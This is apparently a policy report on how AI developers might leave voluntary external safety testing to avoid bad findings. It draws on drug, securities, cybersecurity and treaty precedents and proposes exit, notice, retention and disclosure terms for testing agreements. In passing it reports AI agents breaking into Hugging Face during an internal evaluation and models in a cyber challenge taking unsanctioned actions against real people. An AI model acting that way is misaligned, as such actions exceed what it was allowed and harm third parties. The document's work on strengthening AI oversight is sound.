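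Investors' first reaction may have been too mild. Over the next twelve months, shares in companies that had gone dark did 15.7% worse than shares in companies of similar size and past performance, though the exact gap depends on the comparison group. This is roughly what we would expect if investors, like the players in Jin and colleagues' experiment, were not suspicious enough at first.

How many companies leave also depends on how easy leaving is. Until 2007, foreign companies found it extremely difficult to stop reporting to the SEC. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* that departures jumped once the SEC relaxed the procedure. The companies that left had grown slowly, needed less capital and had poor share returns. A rise in departures after exit terms change may therefore come mostly from participants that had wanted to leave for years.

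The study's *Internet Appendix* separately considers ten companies that announced a voluntary delisting, the removal of their own shares from an exchange. Each was already at risk of forced delisting, had received a notice from the exchange or was under SEC investigation. The appendix treats their decisions as probably pre-emptive. A delisting notice is dated, so anyone can check whether it came before the "voluntary" decision. AI evaluators don't usually publish the date they first warned a developer.

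### Security companies that skipped a test

The closest parallel to AI testing is in cybersecurity, where software companies volunteer their products for simulated attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run such a test every year since 2019, imitating the methods of real hacking groups and recording what each product detects. According to Techzine, the number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, then 11 in 2025.

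Three of the largest companies stayed out of MITRE's 2025 evaluations of cyber threat detection products. Microsoft announced its withdrawal in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced theirs in September, both on the same day. The results were due in December. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that all three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. Microsoft was still using its ranking in the test to advertise its product in December 2024.

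The test had recently become harder. In 2024 MITRE began recording how many alerts each product produced, which penalises products that flag everything, and in 2025 it added attacks on cloud systems. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that his team tries to make each test harder than the last and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". He admitted that a forum where companies helped set the test's objectives had lapsed, and he planned to revive it for 2026.

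A harder test gives companies more reason to expect a poor result, but it also takes more of their engineers' time. Palo Alto Networks said it had detected 100% of attack techniques in the two previous rounds, which suggests it had little to fear. However, a company with a perfect record has more to lose from an ordinary score, and SecurityWeek quoted a warning that a vendor claiming 100% has probably published only flattering results, used unrealistic settings or treated the test as a competition.

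The cost of taking part, together with a benefit that had probably shrunk, best explains the three decisions. Forrester, a research firm, also thought that some companies had put their own product work first. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, a rival that did take part in 2025, dismissed the tests as "vendor theater". CrowdStrike itself had missed the 2024 round, which was due shortly after its software caused a global computer outage. The three big companies can't have started the decline, since ten participants had already dropped out between 2023 and 2024. But each departure leaves buyers with fewer products to compare, so the remaining companies gain less from a good score.

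A tester can also go ahead after a company refuses to take part. In 2017 CrowdStrike sued the testing firm NSS Labs to stop it from publishing results for a product that CrowdStrike had declined to enter in a public test. A judge refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released the results. In a 2019 settlement, NSS Labs conceded that its results for the product were not accurate. CrowdStrike clearly expected a bad finding, but its complaint about the quality of the test was justified. An AI evaluator could also test a model on public sale without the developer's cooperation, but not one that the developer hasn't released.

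### Exits driven by law and politics

Governments sometimes leave too. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is a voluntary international scheme in which governments and companies publish what companies pay for oil, gas and minerals. It also assesses whether each participating country meets its standard, a process called validation. According to Global Witness, a campaign group that took part in the American programme, an Interior Department official confirmed by phone on 9 March 2017 that the United States would no longer seek validation. The government withdrew from the EITI on 2 November, "effective immediately".

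Taken alone, those dates suggest that the government was avoiding an assessment. Its stated reason was that the scheme did "not fully account for the U.S. legal framework", according to the letter quoted by WGBH (2017). But the government had also turned against this kind of disclosure more generally. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Statement on U.S. Government Withdrawal from EITI* points out that Congress and President Trump had reversed a related rule nine months before the withdrawal. That rule would have made companies such as Exxon Mobil disclose what they paid to foreign governments.

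Politics therefore explains this exit better than fear of one assessment. The legal reason for leaving could also have been a reason to expect a bad result, because the assessors might well have marked the country down if American law didn't make companies disclose what the standard required. An AI developer that says the law prevents it from meeting a standard may likewise be telling the truth and also expect to fail.

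Political pressure can also lead many members to leave at once. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a UN-backed group whose members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Republican state officials had been investigating American members since 2022. Goldman Sachs left in early December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's election victory, and the other five of America's six largest banks left within about five weeks. Large banks in Canada and Britain left during 2025, and the remaining members voted that October to close the alliance.

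No outside tester was about to publish a finding on these banks, so politics is again the best explanation, though some may also have expected to miss their targets. The first bank to leave attracted the most attention, and later ones could point to those that had already left. It is hard to say how much each departure caused the next, because all six American banks were responding to the same election. Either way, outsiders could learn almost nothing about the sixth bank's lending from its departure.

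### What carries over to AI

The health-plan and drug studies make it likely that some AI developers would leave testing to avoid a bad result if leaving did them little harm. The drug studies also suggest that developers would tend to leave after hearing the tester's concerns, since drug companies mostly withdrew after the regulator had explained its objections. AI developers may have even more reason to leave, because they can usually still release their models after leaving voluntary testing, whereas a company that withdraws a drug application can't sell the drug for the proposed use, just as if the regulator had refused it.

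The statistical methods carry over less well because there are so few frontier developers. McCormick and colleagues compared 621 decisions by health plans. If five AI developers each released four major models a year, it would take 31 years to collect as many decisions, and those by the same company wouldn't be independent. But outsiders can follow five companies individually, which would be hard with hundreds of health plans. Each departure also matters more, because if one developer in five leaves, its rivals lose a fifth of the comparison that made a good result valuable.

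AI models also change quickly, so an earlier model's results can be a poor guide to the next one. Mythos 5.1, for example, behaved much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own simulation. A health plan's score from last year was a useful guide to whether it would leave, because the quality of its care changed slowly. Quick releases also make it easier for a developer to outlast an evaluator's objection. A drug company that disputes an objection for a year still has the same drug, whereas an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

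Some findings about AI touch on national security, which makes them harder to publish than a health plan's vaccination score. A company that stopped reporting to the SEC had to file a public form, so investors could react. A government may keep both an AI test and a developer's refusal to take it secret, and then customers and investors can't react.

Governments can also cause a withdrawal. The White House request in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from AISI resembles the banks' departures more than a health plan hiding a low score. Judging such a case by the wrong industry would badly distort the result. In the Larkfield example, the investigator started from a 20% chance of evasion and finished at 9%. Had the investigator started from 87%, the share of withdrawn European drug applications that had failed to convince the regulator, the same three facts would have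 lowered the estimate only to 72%.

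## Writing the exit terms of a testing agreement

An agreement's exit terms can make it harder for an AI developer to leave after bad news from the evaluator, as most of the drug companies did with their regulator. The terms would normally begin with which models the agreement covers and end with how a developer can return. A mistake in the clause on which models are covered can make the other clauses useless.

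### Which models the agreement covers

The easiest agreement to sign covers whichever models a developer submits. It does little to prevent early exit, because the developer tests its models before anyone else does. If a developer trains four models in a year and one does badly in the developer's own tests, it can submit the other three. The evaluator then reports three good results, and the developer hasn't broken the agreement. Because it never withdrew, it also doesn't have to give notice or explain itself.

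The agreement's duties should apply to every model above a threshold, whether or not the developer submits it for testing, so that withholding a model is a breach. The threshold should be based on a measure the developer can't change after seeing its test results. The amount of computing used in training works fairly well, because the developer knows it before testing the finished model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is already presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

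But a smaller model can be dangerous too, especially if a developer trains it on the output of a larger one. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would cover such a model, but the developer would choose the tests and could avoid the revealing ones. A drafter could combine a computing threshold with a rule covering any model that beats the developer's last tested model on a named list of public benchmarks. The developer would also have to tell the evaluator when it starts training a covered model. Otherwise nobody outside the company would know that a model had been left out of testing.

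In its early 2026 exercise with four developers, METR asked each for its most capable internal model at the time. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to releases. A developer can't escape such a test by postponing a launch, though it might still schedule its training around a known test date.

The agreement must also specify which versions of a model the evaluator sees. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks, because a model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally. The break-in at Hugging Face happened well before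 that stage. An agreement that covers only models about to be released would miss such cases, and a developer could keep an alarming model outside the agreement by not releasing it.

OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026 each cover particular models or work. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within that run. As Mother Jones points out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role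 is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. These descriptions include no requirement that OpenAI show any of the four evaluators a more alarming model if it trained one next.

The December dispute between Apollo and OpenAI was partly about what their agreement covered. Meinke complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI rejected his account. It had announced two stages of work but described the access for only the first, so Meinke may have been objecting to the first stage while OpenAI was defending the whole plan. A schedule listing the models, materials and dates for each stage would have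 shown which side was right.

### Notice

A notice period is the time between a developer announcing that it will leave and the end of its duty to give the evaluator access. Suppose a test lasts 42 days and the evaluator shares bad interim results on day 21. If the developer immediately gives 14 days' notice, access ends on day 35, a week before the test would have finished. With 30 days' notice, access would last until day 51, so the evaluator could finish the test and have nine days to check its results.

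However, a developer that is already worried by its own tests can give notice as soon as the test begins.

| Notice period | Notice given on day 21 | Notice given as the test begins |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Access ends on day 35, and the evaluator loses one week | Access ends on day 14, and the evaluator loses four weeks |
| 30 days | The evaluator finishes | Access ends on day 30, and the evaluator loses 12 days |
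| 45 days | The evaluator finishes | The evaluator finishes |

The notice period must be at least as long as the testing that remains when the developer first has a reason to leave. Apollo's pilot is due to last four months, so a developer that gave 30 days' notice halfway through an assessment of that length would prevent the last month of testing.

A notice period also achieves little if the developer can reduce access before it ends. For example, the developer could leave the evaluator's login active but cut the number of questions the evaluator may ask the model each day. The agreement should therefore require the developer to maintain the same access, staff support and computing until the notice period ends, and to give the same notice before narrowing the test as before withdrawing completely.

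The International Court of Justice faced this kind of manoeuvre in 1984. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1946 on terms that required six months' notice to end that acceptance. On 6 April 1984 it announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Three days later Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports.

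American lawyers argued that the United States should be equally free to leave at once because Nicaragua's own acceptance had no notice period. That November, the court held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised, even though the US government had called the change a modification and not a termination. The court added that a party whose declaration states no notice period must still give reasonable notice, and that three days would not have been enough.

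The United States then stopped taking part in the case, and it never paid compensation after the court ruled against it in 1986. The notice period still preserved Nicaragua's chance of a ruling, because the court could hear evidence without American help. An AI evaluator is in a weaker position, because it can't test an unreleased model once the developer cuts off access.

A developer with a short agreement may be able to leave without giving notice, by letting it expire. Transluce's pilot was to run for six weeks from early December, and a fuller assessment was intended for early 2027 but not yet settled. OpenAI could let the pilot finish and never agree to the fuller assessment. A notice clause would not apply, because OpenAI would not have terminated anything. To prevent this, an agreement could renew automatically unless one side gives notice, and treat a decision not to renew as a withdrawal.

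The public descriptions of OpenAI's agreements reveal little about how either side could end one early. Transluce's account covers access, payment, staffing, disputes and publication, but not early termination. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups its rules under six headings, none of which refers to ending an assessment. The older contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contain no termination clause either, but OpenAI called them illustrative, so the full contracts may well have one. One excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator that signed it could not publish a termination clause without OpenAI's permission.

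### Finishing tests already begun

A developer might refuse to sign an agreement with a very long notice period. The drafter can instead set a short one, such as 14 days, and add that a developer who leaves must still give the evaluator access until any test already begun is finished.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, combines both methods. Under Article 127, a state's withdrawal takes effect one year after it gives notice. The state must still cooperate with investigations that began before that date, and the court may continue with any matter already "under consideration" by then.

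Burundi gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, six months after the court's prosecutor had begun a preliminary examination of political violence there. On 25 October 2017, two days before the withdrawal took effect, the judges authorised a full investigation. They kept the decision secret until November. If the treaty had required six months' notice instead of a year, Burundi would have left before the judges acted.

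The Philippines gave notice in March 2018 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, about five weeks after the prosecutor began examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. It left a year later, but the judges did not authorise an investigation until September 2021. Lawyers then argued over whether the preliminary examination counted as a matter already under consideration when the country left. Two of five appeal judges found in 2023 that the court had lost jurisdiction. In October 2025, with Duterte in custody in The Hague, pre-trial judges rejected his challenge to the court's jurisdiction and decided that the examination was enough to preserve it.

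A testing agreement can avoid this argument by defining when a test begins. If it begins when the evaluator first gets access, a developer can run its own tests, dislike the results and give notice before handing anything over. Starting the test when the developer begins training a covered model protects it much better, because the developer is committed before it has any results to worry about. This also burdens the developer more, since a company that wanted to leave for ordinary business reasons would still have to allow tests on every covered model in training, perhaps for most of a year.

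The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator that oversees American brokerage firms, uses similar rules. Under its by-laws, a firm's resignation normally takes effect 30 days after FINRA receives it, but not while a complaint against the firm is pending. FINRA then has two more years to file a complaint about conduct that began before the firm left. Individual brokers must also answer its requests for information for two years after they leave.

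An AI agreement could likewise require a developer to answer questions about any model the evaluator had tested, for two years after the developer leaves. But FINRA is powerful partly because the law requires most American firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it, whereas most AI testing is voluntary.

Sometimes a test has to stop immediately. During AISI's cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and a sensible agreement would have allowed those runs to stop. A drafter should let either side suspend a test within hours for a specified danger, and add the days lost to the end of the test. A developer could use this right to suspend a test forever without formally leaving, so an agreement might treat a suspension longer than 30 days as a withdrawal unless an independent expert confirms that the danger remains.

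The agreement needs a separate term for government intervention, because a developer can't promise to defy a lawful order, and few would promise to ignore an informal request like the one the White House reportedly made in September. The term could let the developer suspend testing in either case if it shows the order or request to the evaluator. The evaluator could then confirm that the government had intervened, even if it could not publish the details.

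### Keeping the data and the model

An evaluator that has lost access to a model may still be able to write a useful report from records such as its questions, the model's answers, and logs of any actions the model took. If these are all stored on the developer's computers, the evaluator could lose them as soon as it leaves. OpenAI is providing Transluce's team with devices and infrastructure on site, which may be good for security but makes it important to establish whether the team can keep its records.

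The evaluator and developer could deposit copies of the records with a third party they both trust, which would release them only as the agreement allows. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the records, a short code computed from their contents. The hash wouldn't reveal those contents, but anyone later given the records could recompute it and compare the two codes to check that nothing had been removed or changed.

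The developer should also keep an unaltered copy of the tested version of the model and let the evaluator query it for a fixed period, such as six months. Otherwise, the developer could retrain the model and then dispute a finding that nobody could reproduce. Old copies take up storage and give thieves another target, and some transcripts are dangerous because they may contain working instructions for an attack. The agreement should set a date for deleting them, preferably after the evaluator's right to ask questions expires.

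### Access to employees, and three disputed dismissals

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for and which internal warnings the company has ignored. A developer that controls these conversations can therefore weaken an assessment without cutting off access to the model.

OpenAI selects a list of employees for Apollo, which can suggest additions. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

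Critics compared these terms with Sam Altman's promise on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz thought the agreements fell short of the promise but was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments yet existed and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

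Employees may be reluctant to talk even when their employer permits it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

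Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. In a letter they published, the researchers warned that the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking openly.

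OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. It did not say what the breach was. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

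Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* relays a Wall Street Journal report, whose sources said the dismissals involved confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. That partly matches what Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them, but outsiders can't tell whether the two broke a rule or OpenAI used the rule as an excuse. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR, though the work was narrower than METR had wanted.

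A testing agreement can make such disputes less likely by naming the employees who will deal with the evaluator and listing what they may share. If the developer removes one of them during a test, it should have to appoint a qualified replacement within days. The developer could also promise not to punish anyone for contact that the agreement allows, either during the agreement or after it ends. The promise would still be hard to enforce, since a company can usually find another reason to dismiss someone and keep the evidence confidential.

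### Reporting after the agreement ends

Even a completed test has little effect if the evaluator loses the right to report it when the developer leaves. The agreement should allow the evaluator to publish on any test it began, including one the developer cut short. Because early results can be misleading and the unfinished part of a test might have been more favourable, the evaluator would have to say which parts it completed and give the developer time, perhaps two weeks, to correct errors and reply.

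OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts show how an evaluator can lose this right without anyone ending the agreement. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. Confidential information included the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not publicly released by the proposed publication date. If an evaluator found something alarming and OpenAI cancelled the release, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to describe the finding. In one excerpt, the duty of confidence mostly ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, several newer models would probably have replaced the one the evaluator tested.

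Transluce similarly can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Cancelling a dangerous release is often the right response to a bad test, and an agreement that required immediate publicity after a cancellation might push a developer to release the model anyway. But the public may have an interest even in a model that is never sold. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

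Under a reasonable compromise, findings about unreleased models would go to an outside official or regulator immediately, and could be published when the developer releases the model or after a fixed period, such as six months. The recipient should be outside the developer because a board committee is part of the organisation being tested. Laws that require a withdrawal or its reasons to be published could also protect reporting, and would bind developers that never accepted such a clause.

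### Limits on redaction

Developers need some right to remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details from a report. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, that wording is broad enough to cover most of the evidence for an unfavourable conclusion.

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just for being unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind it. Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions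 and limits of its work as essential to the pilot. Transluce has a similar right to publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it.

These rights help readers judge how far to trust a report, but they don't restore the missing evidence. If Apollo writes that it could not assess whether a model had tried to escape monitoring, readers learn that evidence is missing but not whether it would have been alarming. A company might prefer that uncertainty to a clear failure, especially if other evaluators report similar gaps and readers come to expect them.

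A stricter clause would list the permitted reasons for redaction and require the developer to give one for each passage it wants to redact. It would also set a deadline, after which the evaluator could publish the passage unchanged. If the two sides disagreed, a reviewer cleared to see confidential material could compare the original with the proposed cut. These rules should still apply after the developer withdraws, because otherwise it could leave and then object to every page.

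Anthropic's arrangements are harder to compare. It promised embedded evaluators employee-level access before Altman made his promise, but reports of its negotiations dealt mainly with who would control publication. Anthropic reserved the right to approve new firms' reports, so a new firm might need its consent to publish even if Anthropic had no formal right to end the test early.

### Giving reasons

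A developer that leaves should have to state in writing why it is leaving, when it decided to leave and which models are affected. The evaluator should then be able to add what stage each test had reached and when it first reported any serious problem. These dates would have resolved much of the uncertainty about Anthropic's decision not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI.

Companies will often give vague reasons. "A change in strategic priorities" could describe almost any withdrawal, so the clause should require specifics. It could require a developer that blames cost to estimate that cost, and one that blames security to tell the evaluator in confidence what the weakness is. A developer could still lie, but investigators could check a specific claim against later events. If a company leaves over an evaluator's poor security and then gives a less secure evaluator the same access, its explanation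 will look weak.

A developer may have a true reason for leaving that can't be made public, such as a classified government order or a security flaw that the evaluator hasn't yet repaired. The developer could give the full reason to an independent person, who would publish only whether the agreement permits leaving for that reason.

### Settling disputes

Disputes over access have to be settled quickly, because a three-week dispute lets the developer halve a six-week test without giving notice. A suitable clause would keep existing access open during the dispute, require a decision within about five working days, and add any lost days to the end of the test.

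Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce first takes a disagreement to its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent and can also approach directly. Executives who answer to a board may well settle a reasonable complaint quickly, but every step is inside the OpenAI organisation. An evaluator with a serious grievance would have more protection if an outside arbitrator made the final decision.

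The parties could choose this arbitrator before the first test and give the arbitrator clearance to see confidential material. They may have difficulty finding someone who knows the subject but has no ties to either side, because few people work on frontier AI testing. A panel of three would make it easier to replace anyone with a conflict of interest, but would decide more slowly.

The arbitrator also needs some power over the outcome. Even if the agreement is a binding contract rather than a memorandum of understanding, a judge might award the evaluator money months later instead of the access to the model it needed that week. An arbitrator's prompt public ruling that the developer broke the agreement could be more useful. The developer could still refuse to restore access, as the United States refused to comply with the Nicaragua ruling, but outsiders would have more than the evaluator's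 word for what had happened.

### Coming back

Banning former members for good prevents an arrangement from testing any of their later models, but letting them return freely encourages them to leave whenever they have a bad model and come back with a better one. A drafter can discourage this by requiring a returning developer to submit the model it withheld and any newer model it has released in the meantime.

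If a developer leaves in March to avoid a test of one model and returns in September with the next, the evaluator tests both under this rule. Leaving therefore only delays the bad result by six months. The delay can still benefit the developer, which may have sold the first model throughout and replaced it by September. The rule also depends on the developer having kept an unaltered copy of the first model, which is another reason for the retention duty to continue after the developer leaves.

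FINRA's experience suggests that conditions on return matter only to those who want to return. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines, so someone who leaves the industry can ignore a fine, though they will find it hard to work there again. Similarly, a developer that values its place in a testing arrangement may accept a test of an old model, but one with no plans to return loses nothing by refusing.

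The agreement should also let a developer cancel its notice to leave before it takes effect. The Gambia and South Africa both gave notice to leave the International Criminal Court in 2016 and cancelled it in early 2017, before the one-year notice period ended. But if a developer could cancel without restriction or consequence, it could give notice before every difficult report and cancel once the evaluator had softened the wording. An agreement could allow one cancellation every two years and require the evaluator to publish both the notice and the cancellation, so that readers could compare the dates with the report that followed.

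## Making a withdrawal public and treating it as a result

The reporting clauses in a testing agreement bind only the developers that sign it, and outsiders can't ask about an abandoned test if they never knew it had begun. Two kinds of public rule can address these problems. A disclosure rule requires someone to announce each withdrawal and the reason for it. Under an equivalence rule, a participant that leaves while in trouble receives the same penalty as one that stays and fails.

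In the decision rule for leaving, disclosure raises *v*, the chance that outsiders notice the withdrawal. It also changes *m*, their suspicion, because they can compare the developer's dates and reasons with the progress of the test. An equivalence rule, which treats withdrawal as a result, raises *S*, which the developer forfeits no matter how much outsiders trust it.

In the earlier example, a published failure would cost the developer $100 million, leaving would forfeit $10 million, and the developer left if it thought its chance of failing was above 40%. Suppose that $40 million of the $100 million loss comes from a contract that the government cancels if the model fails. Under an equivalence rule, the government would also cancel the contract if the developer left after a written warning from the evaluator. Suspicion would then affect only the other $60 million.

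| Rules in force | *v* | *m* | Cost of leaving | The developer leaves if its chance of failing is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.6 | $40 million | 40% |
| Disclosure | 1 | 0.6 | $70 million | 70% |
| Disclosure and equivalence | 1 | 0.6 | $86 million | 86% |
| Both, and the warning is public | 1 | 0.8 | $98 million | 98% |

A developer that is 90% sure of failing stays only in the last case, where outsiders know that the evaluator had already warned it.

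### Drug companies must explain a withdrawal

Under Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), a drug company that withdraws an application before the European Medicines Agency has given an opinion must tell the agency why. The agency must publish the reasons and any assessment report, after removing commercially confidential information. Article 12 makes information about refusals public too, so a company can't hide a failing application by withdrawing it.

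Outsiders also know which applications to watch, because EMA publishes a monthly list of new medicines under evaluation, with each one's active ingredient and type of disease. When a company withdraws, the agency normally publishes the company's letter and a plain-language summary after the next monthly committee meeting. The assessment report follows within three months of the letter, and the company's clinical study reports after about five months. Article 11 sets no date for removing any of these documents, and Hitsch and Seifert could still analyse withdrawals from 2006. Citeline's *Jumping Before They Were Pushed* describes how Kiadis Pharma and Aradigm withdrew after learning that the agency would probably reject their drugs. Both withdrawals appeared in the committee's agenda.

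Companies disclose much less when they have a choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a refuse-to-file letter when it won't accept an application for review, and it doesn't publish the letter at the time. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that applicants had not disclosed 84.5% of these letters, and had revealed only 5.4% of the FDA's reasons. In Europe, Hitsch and Seifert found the company's reason for all but four of 330 withdrawals. The comparison is loose, because the regulator decides to refuse an application while the company decides to withdraw one. But European companies can also be unclear about their reasons when they don't have to give any. This is the case when they give up orphan status, which brings benefits for rare-disease drugs, and *Strategic Drivers Behind Early Withdrawal of Orphan Designations in the EU* often inferred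 the reason from several documents.

The drug studies showed that Article 11 doesn't stop companies from withdrawing when they expect a refusal. Its main benefit is that doctors, patients and competitors can find out what was wrong.

The rule also has gaps. The agency publishes no assessment report if a company leaves before the committee has adopted one, which usually happens around day 120. Pennings and colleagues found no public report for three of their 31 withdrawals. They also found that 12 companies had asked the committee to reconsider a negative opinion, and five of these withdrew before the second review ended. In such cases the agency publishes the original refusal report, but not the details of the second review.

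For animal medicines, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announces an early withdrawal but doesn't publish the company's letter, according to its *Procedural advice on publication of information on withdrawals of marketing authorisation* (2025). In Britain, by contrast, when a company withdraws before the government has finished its assessment, *The Veterinary Medicines (Amendment etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024) requires the government to disclose the withdrawal and publish a summary of the reasons.

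According to Mondaq, new legislation will replace the whole regulation, so anyone copying Article 11 should check what happens to it. Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) reported in May that the new text was still provisional and that many of its provisions would have a two-year transition.

### Colleges can't escape a penalty by leaving

American colleges need accreditation, a form of outside quality review, before their students can receive federal grants and loans. An accreditor with serious concerns can issue a show-cause order, which requires the college to explain why it should remain accredited. Under section 1099b(j) of Title 20 of the U.S. Code, a college that withdraws from accreditation while under a show-cause or suspension order can't take part in federal student-aid programmes for 24 months. The same exclusion applies to a college that loses its accreditation for cause.

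The exclusion ends early only if the same accreditor rescinds its order, so the college can't end it by finding a more lenient one. The section also requires a college that is changing accreditors to give the Education Department all the materials from its previous accreditation and show reasonable cause for the change. If an accreditor takes in a college that another is about to expel, the department may count this against the new accreditor's own recognition.

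The rule can work even if the public doesn't notice a withdrawal, because the US Department of Education controls the money. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations required accreditors to report a voluntary withdrawal to the department and state licensing authorities within 30 days, and to members of the public only if they asked.

A college can still leave after an informal warning, before its accreditor issues an order. The department may then refuse to accept the new accreditor, but the automatic 24-month exclusion doesn't apply. There seems to be no study of how many colleges leave early to avoid the exclusion, or how many stay because of it.

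### Hospitals must report doctors who resign under investigation

Under 42 U.S.C. 11133, an American hospital must report a doctor who gives up the right to treat patients there while under investigation for possible incompetence or misconduct, or in return for not being investigated. The law treats both cases like a disciplinary restriction lasting more than 30 days.

The report goes to the state medical board and the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database. Hospitals must check the database when a doctor applies to work there and then every two years, but the public can't look up a doctor by name. A report normally stays in the database permanently unless somebody corrects or cancels it. Doctors have argued about when an investigation ends, because a resignation after that point doesn't have to be reported. In 2009 a federal appeals court accepted the government's view that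 an investigation continues until the hospital takes final action or formally closes it.

The system relies on hospitals to report, and many may not. The campaign group Public Citizen found in 2009 that almost half of American hospitals had never reported a doctor to the database, which opened in 1990. Some small hospitals may have had nothing to report. But hospitals also have reasons not to report, because a report can embarrass them and lead the doctor to sue. A hospital can avoid reporting a suspension by keeping it to 30 days or fewer. A hospital that fails to report can lose some of its legal protection for disciplining doctors, but only after a government investigation.

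An AI evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill would have similar reasons to keep quiet about a withdrawal. It might also avoid putting a concern in writing if doing so would start a dispute with the developer.

### A public register of AI tests

An AI register should list models before anyone tests them, because a list of completed tests would omit any model that a developer never submitted. The developer could open an entry when it starts training a model covered by the testing rules, using a code name if the real one is secret. The entry could be as brief as those in the European drug agency's monthly list, which give only an ingredient and a type of disease. These invented entries show what the register might contain for Larkfield, the fictional developer from the earlier example.

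| Model | Test due | Access began | Status | Reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield A | 2 March | 2 March | Completed 13 April | None |
| Larkfield B | 1 June | 3 June | Withdrawn 24 June, after a written warning on 22 June | Cost, with an estimate |
| Larkfield C | 1 September | No access | Not submitted | Government request, confirmed by a reviewer |
| Larkfield D | 1 December | 1 December | Narrowed 9 December to the version with safeguards on | Security, details under review |

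Each entry would also name the evaluator. A reader could see that Larkfield stopped testing model B two days after a warning, and ask why a test that was affordable in March was too expensive by June. For model C, the confirmed government request gives the reader much less reason to suspect Larkfield. The entry for model D records a narrower test, which outsiders would probably not notice otherwise.

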